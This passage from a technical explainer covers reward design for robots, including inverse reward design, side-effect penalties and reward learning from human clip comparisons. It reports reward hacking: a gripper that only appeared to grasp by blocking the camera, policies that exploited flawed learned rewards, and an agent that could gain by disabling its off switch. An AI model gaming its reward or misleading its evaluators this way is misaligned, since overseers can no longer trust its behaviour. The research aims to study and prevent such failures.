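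P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w*·φ(ξ)]).

E is the average over the trajectories that the robot would follow in M̃ if it planned with the written reward, w̃. The true reward scores those trajectories. β measures how good the designer is at choosing a written reward. At β = 0 they choose one at random, and at a high β they almost always choose one that leads to the best behaviour available in training.

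Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each possible true reward w, known as the posterior:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior, the probability the robot gave to w before it saw the written reward, and φ̃ is the average feature total of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training. The normalising constant, Z(w), is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. It keeps a reward from gaining an advantage just by giving high scores to everything. For example, a reward with 1,000 extra points for any trip would make exp(β w·φ̃) much larger, but it would make Z(w) larger by the same factor. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the possible true rewards need not be the same set as the rewards the designer could have written.

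### What a training room reveals about toys

The engineer wrote w = 0 as the delivery robot's reward for each toy it drives over. Suppose the true weight is −5, 0 or +5 with equal prior probability, and the engineer could have written any of these values. For simplicity, let β = 1 and assume the robot always takes the route that scores best under the written reward.

In rooms without toys, all three written rewards produce the same behaviour, so the engineer is equally likely to write any of them, whatever the true weight is. Each possible true weight therefore keeps its prior probability of one third.

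Now suppose the training room did have a toy, with the same two routes as in the family's home. A written weight of −5 would send the robot round the toy, and 0 or +5 would send it over. If the true weight is −5, going round is worth 4 and going over is worth 1, so the chance that the engineer writes 0 is e¹ / (e⁴ + 2e¹), or about 4.5%. The table gives the same calculation for all three weights.

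| True weight | True return, over the toy | True return, round the toy | Chance that the engineer writes 0 | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 4 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 46.8% | 46.2% |
| +5 | 11 | 4 | 50.0% | 49.3% |

The robot can now be fairly sure that the engineer does not mind about toys. It still cannot tell whether the true value is 0 or +5, even though the engineer wrote 0, because both values lead to the same behaviour in that room.

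This conclusion depends on the engineer's attention during training. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that inverse reward design assumes the written reward is correct for the training environment. If the robot drove over the toy in training and the engineer didn't notice, the method would make the robot more confident in the mistake. It therefore protects only against things that were absent from training.

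### Two ways to approximate the posterior

With three possible weights, Z(w) has three terms. A real reward may have dozens of weights, each able to take any value, so the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many written rewards. Evaluating the integrand for even one of those rewards requires solving a planning problem, because the robot has to work out how it would have behaved under that reward. Statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable.

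Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first draws a limited number of rewards at random, plans with each one in the training environment and adds up the results. It worked better when the sum also included the candidate reward w.

The second replaces the integral over written rewards with an integral over trajectories:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β.

The robot would use this same formula to infer a reward from β expert demonstrations with feature totals φ̃. In effect, it converts the written reward into imaginary demonstrations, using more of them when it assumes the designer is more reliable. This conversion loses little information, because the method uses the written reward only to indicate which behaviour is good in training.

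### Planning for the average or for the worst case

Suppose the robot trained without toys and now encounters one in the family's home. Its posterior still gives equal weight to −5, 0 and +5.

| Route | w = −5 | w = 0 | w = +5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the toy | 1 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Round the toy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A robot that maximises the average reward drives over the toy, just as it would if it took the written reward literally. Only the average weight affects its choice, because the average of w·φ is the average weight times φ. With possible weights of −50, 0 and +50, driving over the toy would still average 6.

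Averaging leads to caution only if the prior leans towards harm. Amodei and colleagues suggested such a prior in 2016, arguing that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. If the weight had a 60% probability of being −5, a 30% probability of being 0 and a 10% probability of being +5, its average would be −2.5, and driving over the toy would be worth 3.5, less than the detour. But training without toys provides no evidence for these probabilities, so the robot's behaviour would depend entirely on the prior somebody chose.

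Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case instead. The robot draws a set of possible rewards from the posterior and picks the trajectory whose lowest return across the set is highest. Here it picks the detour, whose lowest return is 4, compared with 1 for the shorter route. This protects only against the rewards the robot has drawn. If −5 has a posterior probability of 4.5%, as it did after training with the toy, ten draws would miss it about 63% of the time.

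A less obvious problem with worst-case planning is that its answer depends on where each feature's zero is set. Suppose the engineer replaces the count of toys hit with a feature, weighted by v, that is 1 if the robot avoids the toy and 0 if it hits it. Setting v = 5 expresses the same preference as w = −5 did, and the two routes still differ by the same number of points.

| Route | v = 5 | v = 0 | v = −5 | Worst case |
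|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the toy | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Round the toy | 9 | 4 | −1 | −1 |

The worst-case planner now drives over the toy, although nothing about the room or anyone's preferences has changed.

The robot therefore needs a reference point for measuring each return, such as average behaviour in training. Every training trip avoided toys, so the new feature was always 1. Subtracting v from every return brings the worst cases back to 1 for driving over the toy and 4 for the detour.

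Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this reference point, average training behaviour, with the starting state and with the total reward available across all possible trajectories. Using the starting state makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Average training behaviour worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps. They expect the right choice to vary from case to case.

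Taking the worst case separately at each time step also proved much safer than taking it once for the whole trajectory. Taking it once requires a single sampled reward to assign low values to every kind of terrain on the route, whereas taking it at each step lets the robot use the low value for lava from one sample and the low value for another terrain from a different sample.

### Lavaland

To test the method, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built Lavaland, a set of simulated grid maps with dirt, grass, lava and a target. The robot should reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and never enter lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the designer's reward did not account for lava. The test maps had 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers counted how often the robot entered lava when it took the reward literally and when it used inverse reward design with worst-case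 planning.

| Condition | What the robot could detect | Result with inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Lava feature | One indicator for each terrain, including lava | Reliably avoided lava |
| Two sensors | Two sets of indicators, which agreed in training; lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other | Entered lava less often than the literal robot |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each square, with no indicator for lava | About as good as with a lava feature |
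| Classifier | The output of a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and target | Much harder for every method |

The first condition repeats the toy example, because any weight on the lava indicator would have produced the same behaviour in training. In the second, the robot could not tell which sensor the reward should depend on, so it preferred a target that both sensors recognised.

The result with raw observations is the most encouraging. Each terrain produced its own distribution of the 50 numbers, and the researchers fitted the written reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, none of which included lava. Lava produced unfamiliar combinations of numbers. Many rewards that fitted the training map equally well gave those combinations a low score, so worst-case planning kept the robot away from lava.

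The classifier condition stayed hard because the classifier discarded this information. It had to label every lava square as dirt, grass or target, so there was a good chance that the robot would see at least one of them as a target. The inference was also harder because it had to use a linear reward on the raw numbers to explain behaviour planned on the labels, while also identifying which parts of that reward were uncertain.

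This is a serious limitation, because many robots use classifiers to recognise what is around them. The method also relies on a linear reward. If the robot represented terrain by red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would express the true preferences. In Lavaland, the researchers set the rewards themselves or picked them at random instead of testing human designers. Their model also treats a designer's errors as random, but people may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

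### Avoiding good surprises

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that their own method makes a robot avoid anything unfamiliar, which includes "a giant pot of gold" as well as lava. In the toy example, if the true weight is +5, the cautious robot earns 4 points when it could have earned 11.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explored a compromise in which a setting λ controls how much weight the robot gives to the average return and how much to the worst outcomes. In one of its simulations, a cart balances a pole on a track. One side of the track has the higher average reward but also the worst possible reward, and the robust solution is to stay in the middle. The paper reports that more protection against bad outcomes lowered the average return. In the example with the toy, if the average has weight λ and the worst case has weight 1 − λ, driving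 over the toy is worth 6λ + (1 − λ) = 1 + 5λ. The robot takes the detour as long as λ is below 0.6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot use its posterior to decide what to ask the designer. If the robot learns the true weight before it chooses a route, it earns 4, 6 or 11 points, an average of 7. That is 3 more than it gets by always taking the detour and 1 more than by always driving over the toy.

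But a strict worst-case planner would never ask. Its worst outcome is 4 points with or without the answer, so any penalty for interrupting someone makes asking worse than not asking. If the planner also gives weight to outcomes other than the worst, with λ = 0.5, asking is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.5 points before the penalty. The best route without asking is worth 4, so the robot should ask if the penalty is less than 1.5 points.

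### A separate reward for each environment

Another way to reduce the uncertainty is to write the reward with more environments in mind. This is tedious when one reward has to work in all of them, since a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one room may spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment and then combined the rewards. If the designer writes each one independently, the posterior is

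P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) · … · P(w̃_N | w, M̃_N).

Each factor is the observation model of inverse reward design for one environment. A room with a toy provides evidence about toys and a room with a rug about rugs, and the designer never has to balance the two.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on grid maps and 60 on a simulated seven-joint arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Participants saw the desired trajectory and adjusted the weights with sliders until the robot reproduced it. The researchers then measured regret in new environments, meaning the true return lost compared with the best possible trajectory. On average, designing a reward separately for each environment took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret than designing one reward for all environments at once. Applying the same inference to the shared rewards improved them, but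 the separate ones still did better.

The advantage of separate design depends on the environments. In further tests with grid maps, it appeared only when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two types the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five the designer had to consider everything at once anyway. Separate design saved a significant amount of time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

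Participants did not have to decide what they wanted because the screen showed them, a limitation Ratner and colleagues acknowledge. Their robot also maximised the average reward, so it was not especially cautious about anything missing from all the maps. If none of the rooms contains a toy, writing a separate reward for each room does not help. Someone would first have to search for a room that would reveal the problem.

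### Penalising side effects in general

A penalty on side effects does not require the robot to guess what the designer wanted. At each step, the robot receives

task reward − k · d(s; s′),

where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far the robot has moved the world from that baseline and k sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty should be strong enough to make the robot walk round a vase, and weak enough to let it break eggs for an omelette.

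One obvious choice of d, whether the robot can still return to the baseline, treats all irreversible acts alike. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot making an omelette. The robot has to break an egg, which is irreversible, and its penalty would be no larger if it also set the kitchen on fire.

Relative reachability, from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, counts how many options the robot has destroyed:

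d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) measures how easily the robot can get from s to x. It equals γⁿ if the trip takes n steps and 0 if the robot cannot reach x.

For example, if there is no discounting and the only irreversible event in a room is breaking its one vase, the penalty for breaking it is 0.5, because the vase is intact in half of all states and breaking it makes those states unreachable. With two vases, the penalty is still 0.5 for breaking one and rises to 0.75 for breaking both. The penalty grows with the damage, but slowly, and the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is less than twice the penalty for breaking one.

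The formula also does not account for what people value. A robot receives the same penalty for wiping away a stain it cannot put back as for breaking a vase, so the task reward has to outweigh the penalty for everything the robot cleans. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from people, which brings back part of the original problem.

In one experiment, a robot has to push a box aside to reach its goal. If it takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner and can never move it again, while a slightly longer route leaves the box movable. The robot cannot exactly restore the starting state on either route, because moving the box back leaves the robot on the other side of it. With the simple reversibility penalty, the robot therefore took the short route and trapped the box, whereas with relative reachability it took the longer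 one.

Attainable utility preservation, a related method, considers other tasks instead of individual states. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, and the method penalizes the robot whenever an action changes the return it could get on them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, found that these rewards need not resemble the true one. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated rewards were enough, probably because breaking things or blocking paths interferes with most goals.

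The method penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If the robot would be switched off unless it acted, disabling the switch would greatly increase what it could achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would allow that. But penalising gains also discourages useful improvements.

### Compared with what?

Both penalties need a baseline, as Amodei and colleagues foresaw in 2016, and every simple baseline fails in some situation. The examples in the table come from the papers by Krakovna and colleagues.

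| Baseline | The robot compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things were when it began | It takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it |
| Inaction from the start | How things would be if it had never acted | It rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward, and puts the vase back to break |
| Inaction at the last step | How things would be if it had skipped its latest action | It leaves a door open, and the wind knocks over a vase |

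In the second failure, the robot has a reason to break a vase it has rescued. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have fallen off the belt and broken, so an intact vase counts as a change the robot has caused. The robot keeps being penalized for that change until the vase breaks. Comparing only with the last step solves this, because the robot is penalized once for the rescue and has no reason to undo it.

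In the third case, the robot opens a door to go to the shop. A simulation of the future can predict that this will break the vase, so that the robot receives a penalty for opening the door. But once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing further, so the broken vase becomes part of the baseline. The robot has already received the penalty and gains nothing by closing the door.

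Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when it is dangerous. On a winding road, inaction at almost any moment would crash the car, so a comparison with inaction would not penalise the car for spilling coffee on the seats, since the crash would spill it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define for every task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal to judge performance against a system that always hands the decision to a person. For the car, this would remove the crash from the baseline, but the car would need to predict how the person would drive.

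Researchers have not settled which comparison to use. Krakovna and colleagues favoured comparison with the last step in 2018, but in 2020 they recommended comparison with inaction from the start. Their later method rewards the robot for staying able to do future tasks that would have been possible anyway. They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere with events like the customer's meal in deterministic environments, but they left open the choice of a default policy.

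Two papers from 2025 also use different baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* measures change against what would have happened if the robot had done nothing at the last step. *Focused Skill Discovery* penalises changes from the starting state in everything except what the robot is supposed to change. The second choice is reasonable where only the robot moves things, but in a home with children and pets it would give the robot a reason to undo changes they make.

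### Larger simulations and physical robots

The exact version of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impossible outside very small worlds. Attainable utility preservation scales better. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of states where patterns of cells grow and die around the agent. They measured how much the agent disturbed the green cells, which the task reward did not count. They used only one extra reward function, which a neural network produced from random exploration.

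In the most changeable of the four tasks, the agent earned 111% as much reward as one trained without the penalty and caused 39% as many side effects. In another task it avoided only a quarter of the side effects, and in a third it caused 63% as many but also earned less reward. A cruder penalty on every changed cell prevented more side effects in those two tasks, where little changed unless the agent acted, but agents trained with it usually earned nothing in the most changeable task. A high setting of the main penalty made the agent stop moving, much as heavy collision penalties kept Braun and colleagues' simulated arms away from the button.

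In a real kitchen, the robot also has to measure what it is supposed to protect. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot can compute the distance to an object from positions, but needs other evidence to judge whether something is clean. A penalty for changing the world cannot cover changes that the robot's sensors and model do not register.

Tests on physical robots are scarce. Lavaland, SafeLife and the arm in Ratner and colleagues' study were all simulated. Some recent work on pessimism about rewards does not involve robots. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to language models that generate several answers and use a learned reward to pick one. That reward may be wrong about unfamiliar answers.

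Methods that ask people for help have come closer to practical use. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a robot learns a penalty for side effects from people's feedback. It chooses where to ask for help and what kind to request, such as approval of an action or a correction. In a simulated city, it learned to avoid damaging grass, which lengthened its average trip from about 36 steps to 49. All four test environments were simulations, and the method assumes that people's feedback is accurate and immediate.

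*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker and colleagues) addresses the same kind of uncertainty but starts from demonstrations instead of a written reward. The robot stays confident about features the person taught carefully, treats the weights of neglected ones as unknown, and assumes irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then shows the person two trajectories that differ in a neglected feature and asks which is better. In simulation, five such questions led to 13% better behaviour on average than five questions from a standard method. In a study with 12 people, the robot also learned more when it told them which feature to look at, though some participants disliked having to ignore the others.

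Participants watched simulated trajectories because carrying out arbitrary movements on a real arm would have been unsafe. Merker and colleagues also used a real arm. The robot first learned the reward offline in a simulated copy of a kitchen with a stove and a cat, and the arm then carried a knife through the kitchen itself. The robot's list of features already included distance to the cat. The method can determine how much a listed feature matters, but it cannot generate questions about unlisted features.

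## Learning the reward from human comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour, such as a clean backflip, without being able to write a formula for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such judgements to train simulated robots without a hand-written reward. A person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better one, and a neural network learns a reward from these choices. The designer doesn't have to anticipate that a robot might drive over toys on the floor, as long as the person comparing clips notices when it does.

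### From pairs of clips to a reward

The method is a loop.

1. The robot acts according to its current policy, which is random at first.
2. A person sees two clips of its behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and picks the better one. They can also call the clips equally good, or skip the pair if they cannot compare them.
3. A learning algorithm fits the reward model to all the choices so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model, and the improved policy produces new clips.

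Step 3 needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. If the reward model gives the two clips returns of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

The model's predicted probability that a person will choose one clip over another depends only on the difference between the clips' returns. It is 50% when the returns are equal, 73% when the first clip's return is 1 point higher, and 95% when it is 3 points higher. The loss for each choice is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the clip the person chose. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the sum of these losses.

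Suppose the clips show the delivery robot's two routes past a toy, and the person prefers the detour. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the only unknown is w, the reward for hitting a toy.

| w | Return, round the toy | Return, over the toy | Predicted chance of choosing the detour | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 11.9% | 2.13 |
| −2 | 4 | 4 | 50.0% | 0.69 |
| −5 | 4 | 1 | 95.3% | 0.05 |

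Choosing the detour pushes w down, and if everyone always chose it, w would fall without limit. Disagreement keeps the best fit finite, at w ≈ −4.9 if people choose the detour 95% of the time. The size of the penalty therefore depends on how consistently people choose, which is not the same as how much they mind.

The estimate of w also depends on what the engineer assumes about mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, because people sometimes slip even when the better clip is obvious. Under that assumption, people who always want the detour would choose it only 95% of the time, so the same answers fit w = −10 and w = −50 about equally well.

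### What a few hundred comparisons achieved

On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Seven Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were mixed. In Qbert the policy never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro it did better than a policy trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. Each comparison took a person 3 to 5 seconds, so a task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

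The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip.

People had to keep comparing clips while the policy learned. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the table-tennis game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over.

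### A gripper that only seemed to grasp

One of the team's robots was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators preferred those clips, the reward model gave them high scores, and the policy produced more of them. Dharna and colleagues point out that the evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that they could judge depth.

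The lines solved the problem for this task, but a person can reward only what a clip shows. In other tasks, Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints, from the standard rewards for their simulated robots because people cannot see torque in a video. That was reasonable in a benchmark, but a household robot trained this way could strain its motors or press too hard on someone's arm, because people's choices between clips that look the same carry no information about the force. A two-second clip also cannot show a shelf that collapses a minute later.

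### Accurate predictions and useless policies

Even when the clips show everything that matters, the reward model can learn to reward something that merely accompanies success. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching a patient's itch. For each task, a program used the true reward to make 52,326 comparisons. The researchers then trained one policy on the reward model and another on the true reward.

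| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success, trained on the reward model | Success, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Weak training does not explain the failures, because on all three tasks the reward model gave the worse policy the higher return. On the reaching task, it gave 45.0 to the policy that mostly failed and 3.4 to the one that mostly succeeded.

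The arm in the reaching task folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, states with high joint speeds had slightly higher rewards on average, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. No clip showed an arm spinning at full speed, but the policy could make the arm spin that fast, and at that speed even a small weight outweighed the rest of the reward.

In the feeding task, almost every clip showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The reward model learned to score the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, instead of the distance between them. For example, if a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth scores −10 and a spoon at the mouth scores 0, then a spoon 10 cm past the mouth scores +10. The two measures rank positions in front of the face identically, so comparing those positions could not reveal the error. Because the learned reward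 kept increasing past the mouth, the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, because the position of the spoon matters and the reward model had learned the wrong relationship between that position and the reward. For scratching, performance rose sharply once the reward model received an extra input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch. Both changes require someone to know which inputs to add or remove, which is part of the work that comparisons were supposed to save.

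A reward model also needs the information that the choices depend on. In another feeding test, Tien and colleagues left the food out of the reward model's inputs. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the inputs included the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though it couldn't observe the food, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to carry out the task.

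To try to fix this, Tien and colleagues penalised the policy for straying from the behaviour in the comparisons, but performance got worse because the policy found ways to exploit the penalty as well. Their main experiments used comparisons collected before training, which Christiano and colleagues had already found to work badly, so the results apply most clearly to fixed sets of comparisons. They also show that accuracy on new comparisons from the same source is a poor test of a reward model.

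### Why a low average error is not enough

A nearly perfect reward model can produce the worst possible policy. For example, suppose a robot can put a cup in the sink in three ways, and the reward model has learned a score for each.

| Behaviour | Share of the training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the cup carefully | 60% | 5 | 5 |
| Carries it hastily | 39.9% | 3 | 3 |
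| Throws it | 0.1% | −10 | 10 |

The reward model is wrong by 20 points about throwing, but only one clip in 1,000 shows a throw, so the average error is 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 points. If an engineer tests the model on random pairs of clips, it picks the better clip about 99.8% of the time, but a policy trained on the model throws every cup.

A reward model's average error is measured over the behaviour in the data, but training searches for whatever behaviour scores highest. An error on a behaviour that makes up a share p of the data adds p times its size to the average. To rank throwing above careful carrying, the reward model's errors on the two must total at least 15 points. If one clip in a thousand shows a throw, an average error below 0.001 × 15 = 0.015 rules this out. If one clip in a million does, the average error must be below 0.000015. If no clip does, the model could still rank throwing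 higher even with an average error of zero.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on the optimised policy's behaviour. A change of surroundings can also make the reward model less accurate, even if the policy stays the same. *GIFT* (2026) notes that a learned reward may give arbitrary values to states that contain objects missing from the training data.

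### Training a second policy on the same reward

Collecting comparisons throughout training helps because people see a new way of exploiting the reward model soon after the policy finds it. But these comparisons correct the reward model in the states this policy visits, and another policy may visit different ones.

McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested learned reward models by freezing a finished one and using it to train a new policy from scratch. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and a program that answered the comparisons according to the true reward. They varied the total practice of the first policy, the one trained alongside the reward model, from 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons fixed. More practice made the first policy better and the new policy worse.

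The likely reason is that a policy that trains more between comparisons soon runs well, so most of the clips show good running. The reward model then learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running. A new policy starts by flailing, and the reward model has been trained on too few clips of flailing to guide it towards running.

In a simpler experiment, an agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The first policy soon stays there, so few comparisons cover the outer room. As a result, the reward model gives some squares in the outer room high scores by accident. The first policy never visits those squares, but a new policy may reach them and stay there. Some of the new policies did much better than the first, and almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero.

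Averaging five reward models removed these failures. Each network makes different accidental errors, so if one gives an outer square 10 points and the other four give it 0, the average is only 2. All the new policies then did at least as well as the first.

McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks were simple and that the remedy may not work on larger ones. The amount of practice also made no significant difference in the experiments with rooms. But the problem matters to anyone who plans to replace a robot's learning algorithm and keep its reward model, because the first policy's good behaviour is weak evidence that the reward would work for a new policy.

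### Asking people for their reasons

A choice between two clips doesn't show why the person made it. If the better clip always shows a large red cube and the worse one a small blue cube, size and colour explain the choices equally well. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) add a short reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger".

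The ReCouPLe method represents each clip as a list of numbers and uses a language model to turn the reason into a direction in the same space. It splits the clip's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder. Suppose the list has two numbers, one for size and one for colour, and the reward is their sum. The preferred clip is (3, 2) and the other is (1, −2), so their rewards are 5 and −1. Colour accounts for 4 points of the 6-point difference.

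The reason points along the size axis. ReCouPLe applies the Bradley-Terry loss only to the size parts, 3 and 1, so the network has to explain the choice by size. Its stricter version also penalises the squared difference between the remainders, here (2 − (−2))² = 16, which pushes the network to score the two colours alike. The looser version only pushes the size parts to differ more than the remainders do.

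To test this, Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. In the test, they swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still preferred the right clip. The table shows the results for picking, after training on two tasks together.

| Training | Accuracy from numerical states | Accuracy from camera images |
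|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 60.0% | 16.7% |
| Reasons added as a separate training signal | 62.0% | 29.0% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82.0% | 70.7% |

An accuracy of 16.7% is far worse than guessing and suggests that the reward model relied mostly on colour. Simply adding reasons to the training hardly helped, so the benefit came from how ReCouPLe uses them. People would not need to explain every choice, since accuracy from numerical states was still 78.3% with reasons for a quarter of the comparisons.

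The advantage did not hold in every test. When the researchers trained on four tasks from numerical states, the strict version scored 86.0% on pulling the larger cube, while the method without reasons scored 90.7%. The looser version did better in a test where the reasons varied and the misleading cue was the background colour, raising accuracy on a pushing task from 23.3% to 79.3%.

A program generated all of these choices and explanations from the true reward, so every reason was relevant and correct. Real people may give a vague reason, or one they made up after choosing. They also cannot name a cause that they can't see in the clip, so a reason would not have helped with the gripper.

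### Comparing one quality at a time

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people decide which qualities to compare. Suppose two clips show a robot moving a slice of toast to a plate. In one, it uses its gripper fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. In the other, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. It is hard to say which clip is better overall, but easy to say which is more hygienic and which is more careful with the toast.

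Their reward model, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss as before, takes the name of a quality as input and scores each trajectory on that quality alone. The policy then learns which actions go with which scores, and in use someone specifies high scores. The method never adds the scores together, so nobody has to decide during training how to weigh speed against care. Someone still has to choose which scores to specify, and the researchers list automating this choice as future work.

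For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of trajectories using 41 labels. They made 1,477 judgements, about five per pair. Each judgement took roughly half as long as a single overall choice because they had to watch the videos only once per pair. Their criteria also changed as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, they first judged whether it made each fold at all, and later looked at wrinkles and alignment. An engineer who wrote a reward at the start would have had to anticipate those later criteria.

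Torne and colleagues tested the method on a physical robot arm with four tasks: placing a cube in a bowl, folding shorts, plating toast and setting a table. It beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points. Policies trained only on success or failure learned to put the plates in the right places but often dropped them. Each method had only 20 attempts, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In a simulated task of rearranging objects, the method scored 84% against 79% for ordinary comparisons, a difference within the margin of error.

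### Choosing better scenes and using ratings

A comparison teaches the robot nothing if every plausible reward predicts the same answer, as in the delivery robot's rooms without toys. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects scenes as well as clips. It samples several possible rewards, plans the best trajectory for each, and changes the simulated surroundings to make a person's choice between two of these trajectories as informative as possible about the reward.

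In a study with 25 people, six comparisons per task were enough to learn rewards that closely matched the intended ones when a robot arm carried a cup over a table. The median correlation between learned and intended rewards was 0.97, compared with 0.75 when clips and scenes were chosen at random, though that difference was not statistically significant. For a delivery robot choosing between types of ground, the median correlations were 0.78 and 0.57, and the difference was significant. The researchers told participants what to prefer, so the study measured how well the method recovers a known preference. The program could vary only listed properties, such as object positions and the type of ground, so it could include toys only if someone had thought to list them.

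Ratings address another weakness of comparisons, which is that a person cannot say that both clips are bad. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, ask people to rate one trajectory at a time. Their method, R4, takes one trajectory from each rating class, ranks them by their predicted returns, and compares these ranks with the ratings. If the ratings of three trajectories are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is

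[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 ≈ 0.67.

R4 uses a smooth approximation of ranks because ordinary ranks change in whole-number steps, which give a learning algorithm no direction for improvement. In six simulated tasks with automatic ratings, R4 matched or beat three comparison-based methods and an earlier rating-based method.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no mistakes, the rewards that minimise this loss are exactly those that rank the rated trajectories correctly. The method therefore keeps the true reward, but it also keeps every wrong reward that agrees with the ratings. The wrong reward in the cup example would be kept if nobody had rated a throw.

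Kharyal and colleagues also tested R4 with eight people, who each gave 100 ratings for one or both of two simulated robots. The participants used anywhere from 4 to 12 rating classes and often rated similar performances differently, but R4 still clearly outperformed the earlier rating method. Such tests should be more common. They cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024 that found fewer than half of the proposed algorithms for learning from preferences had been tested with people other than their authors.

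### How far the methods have reached physical robots

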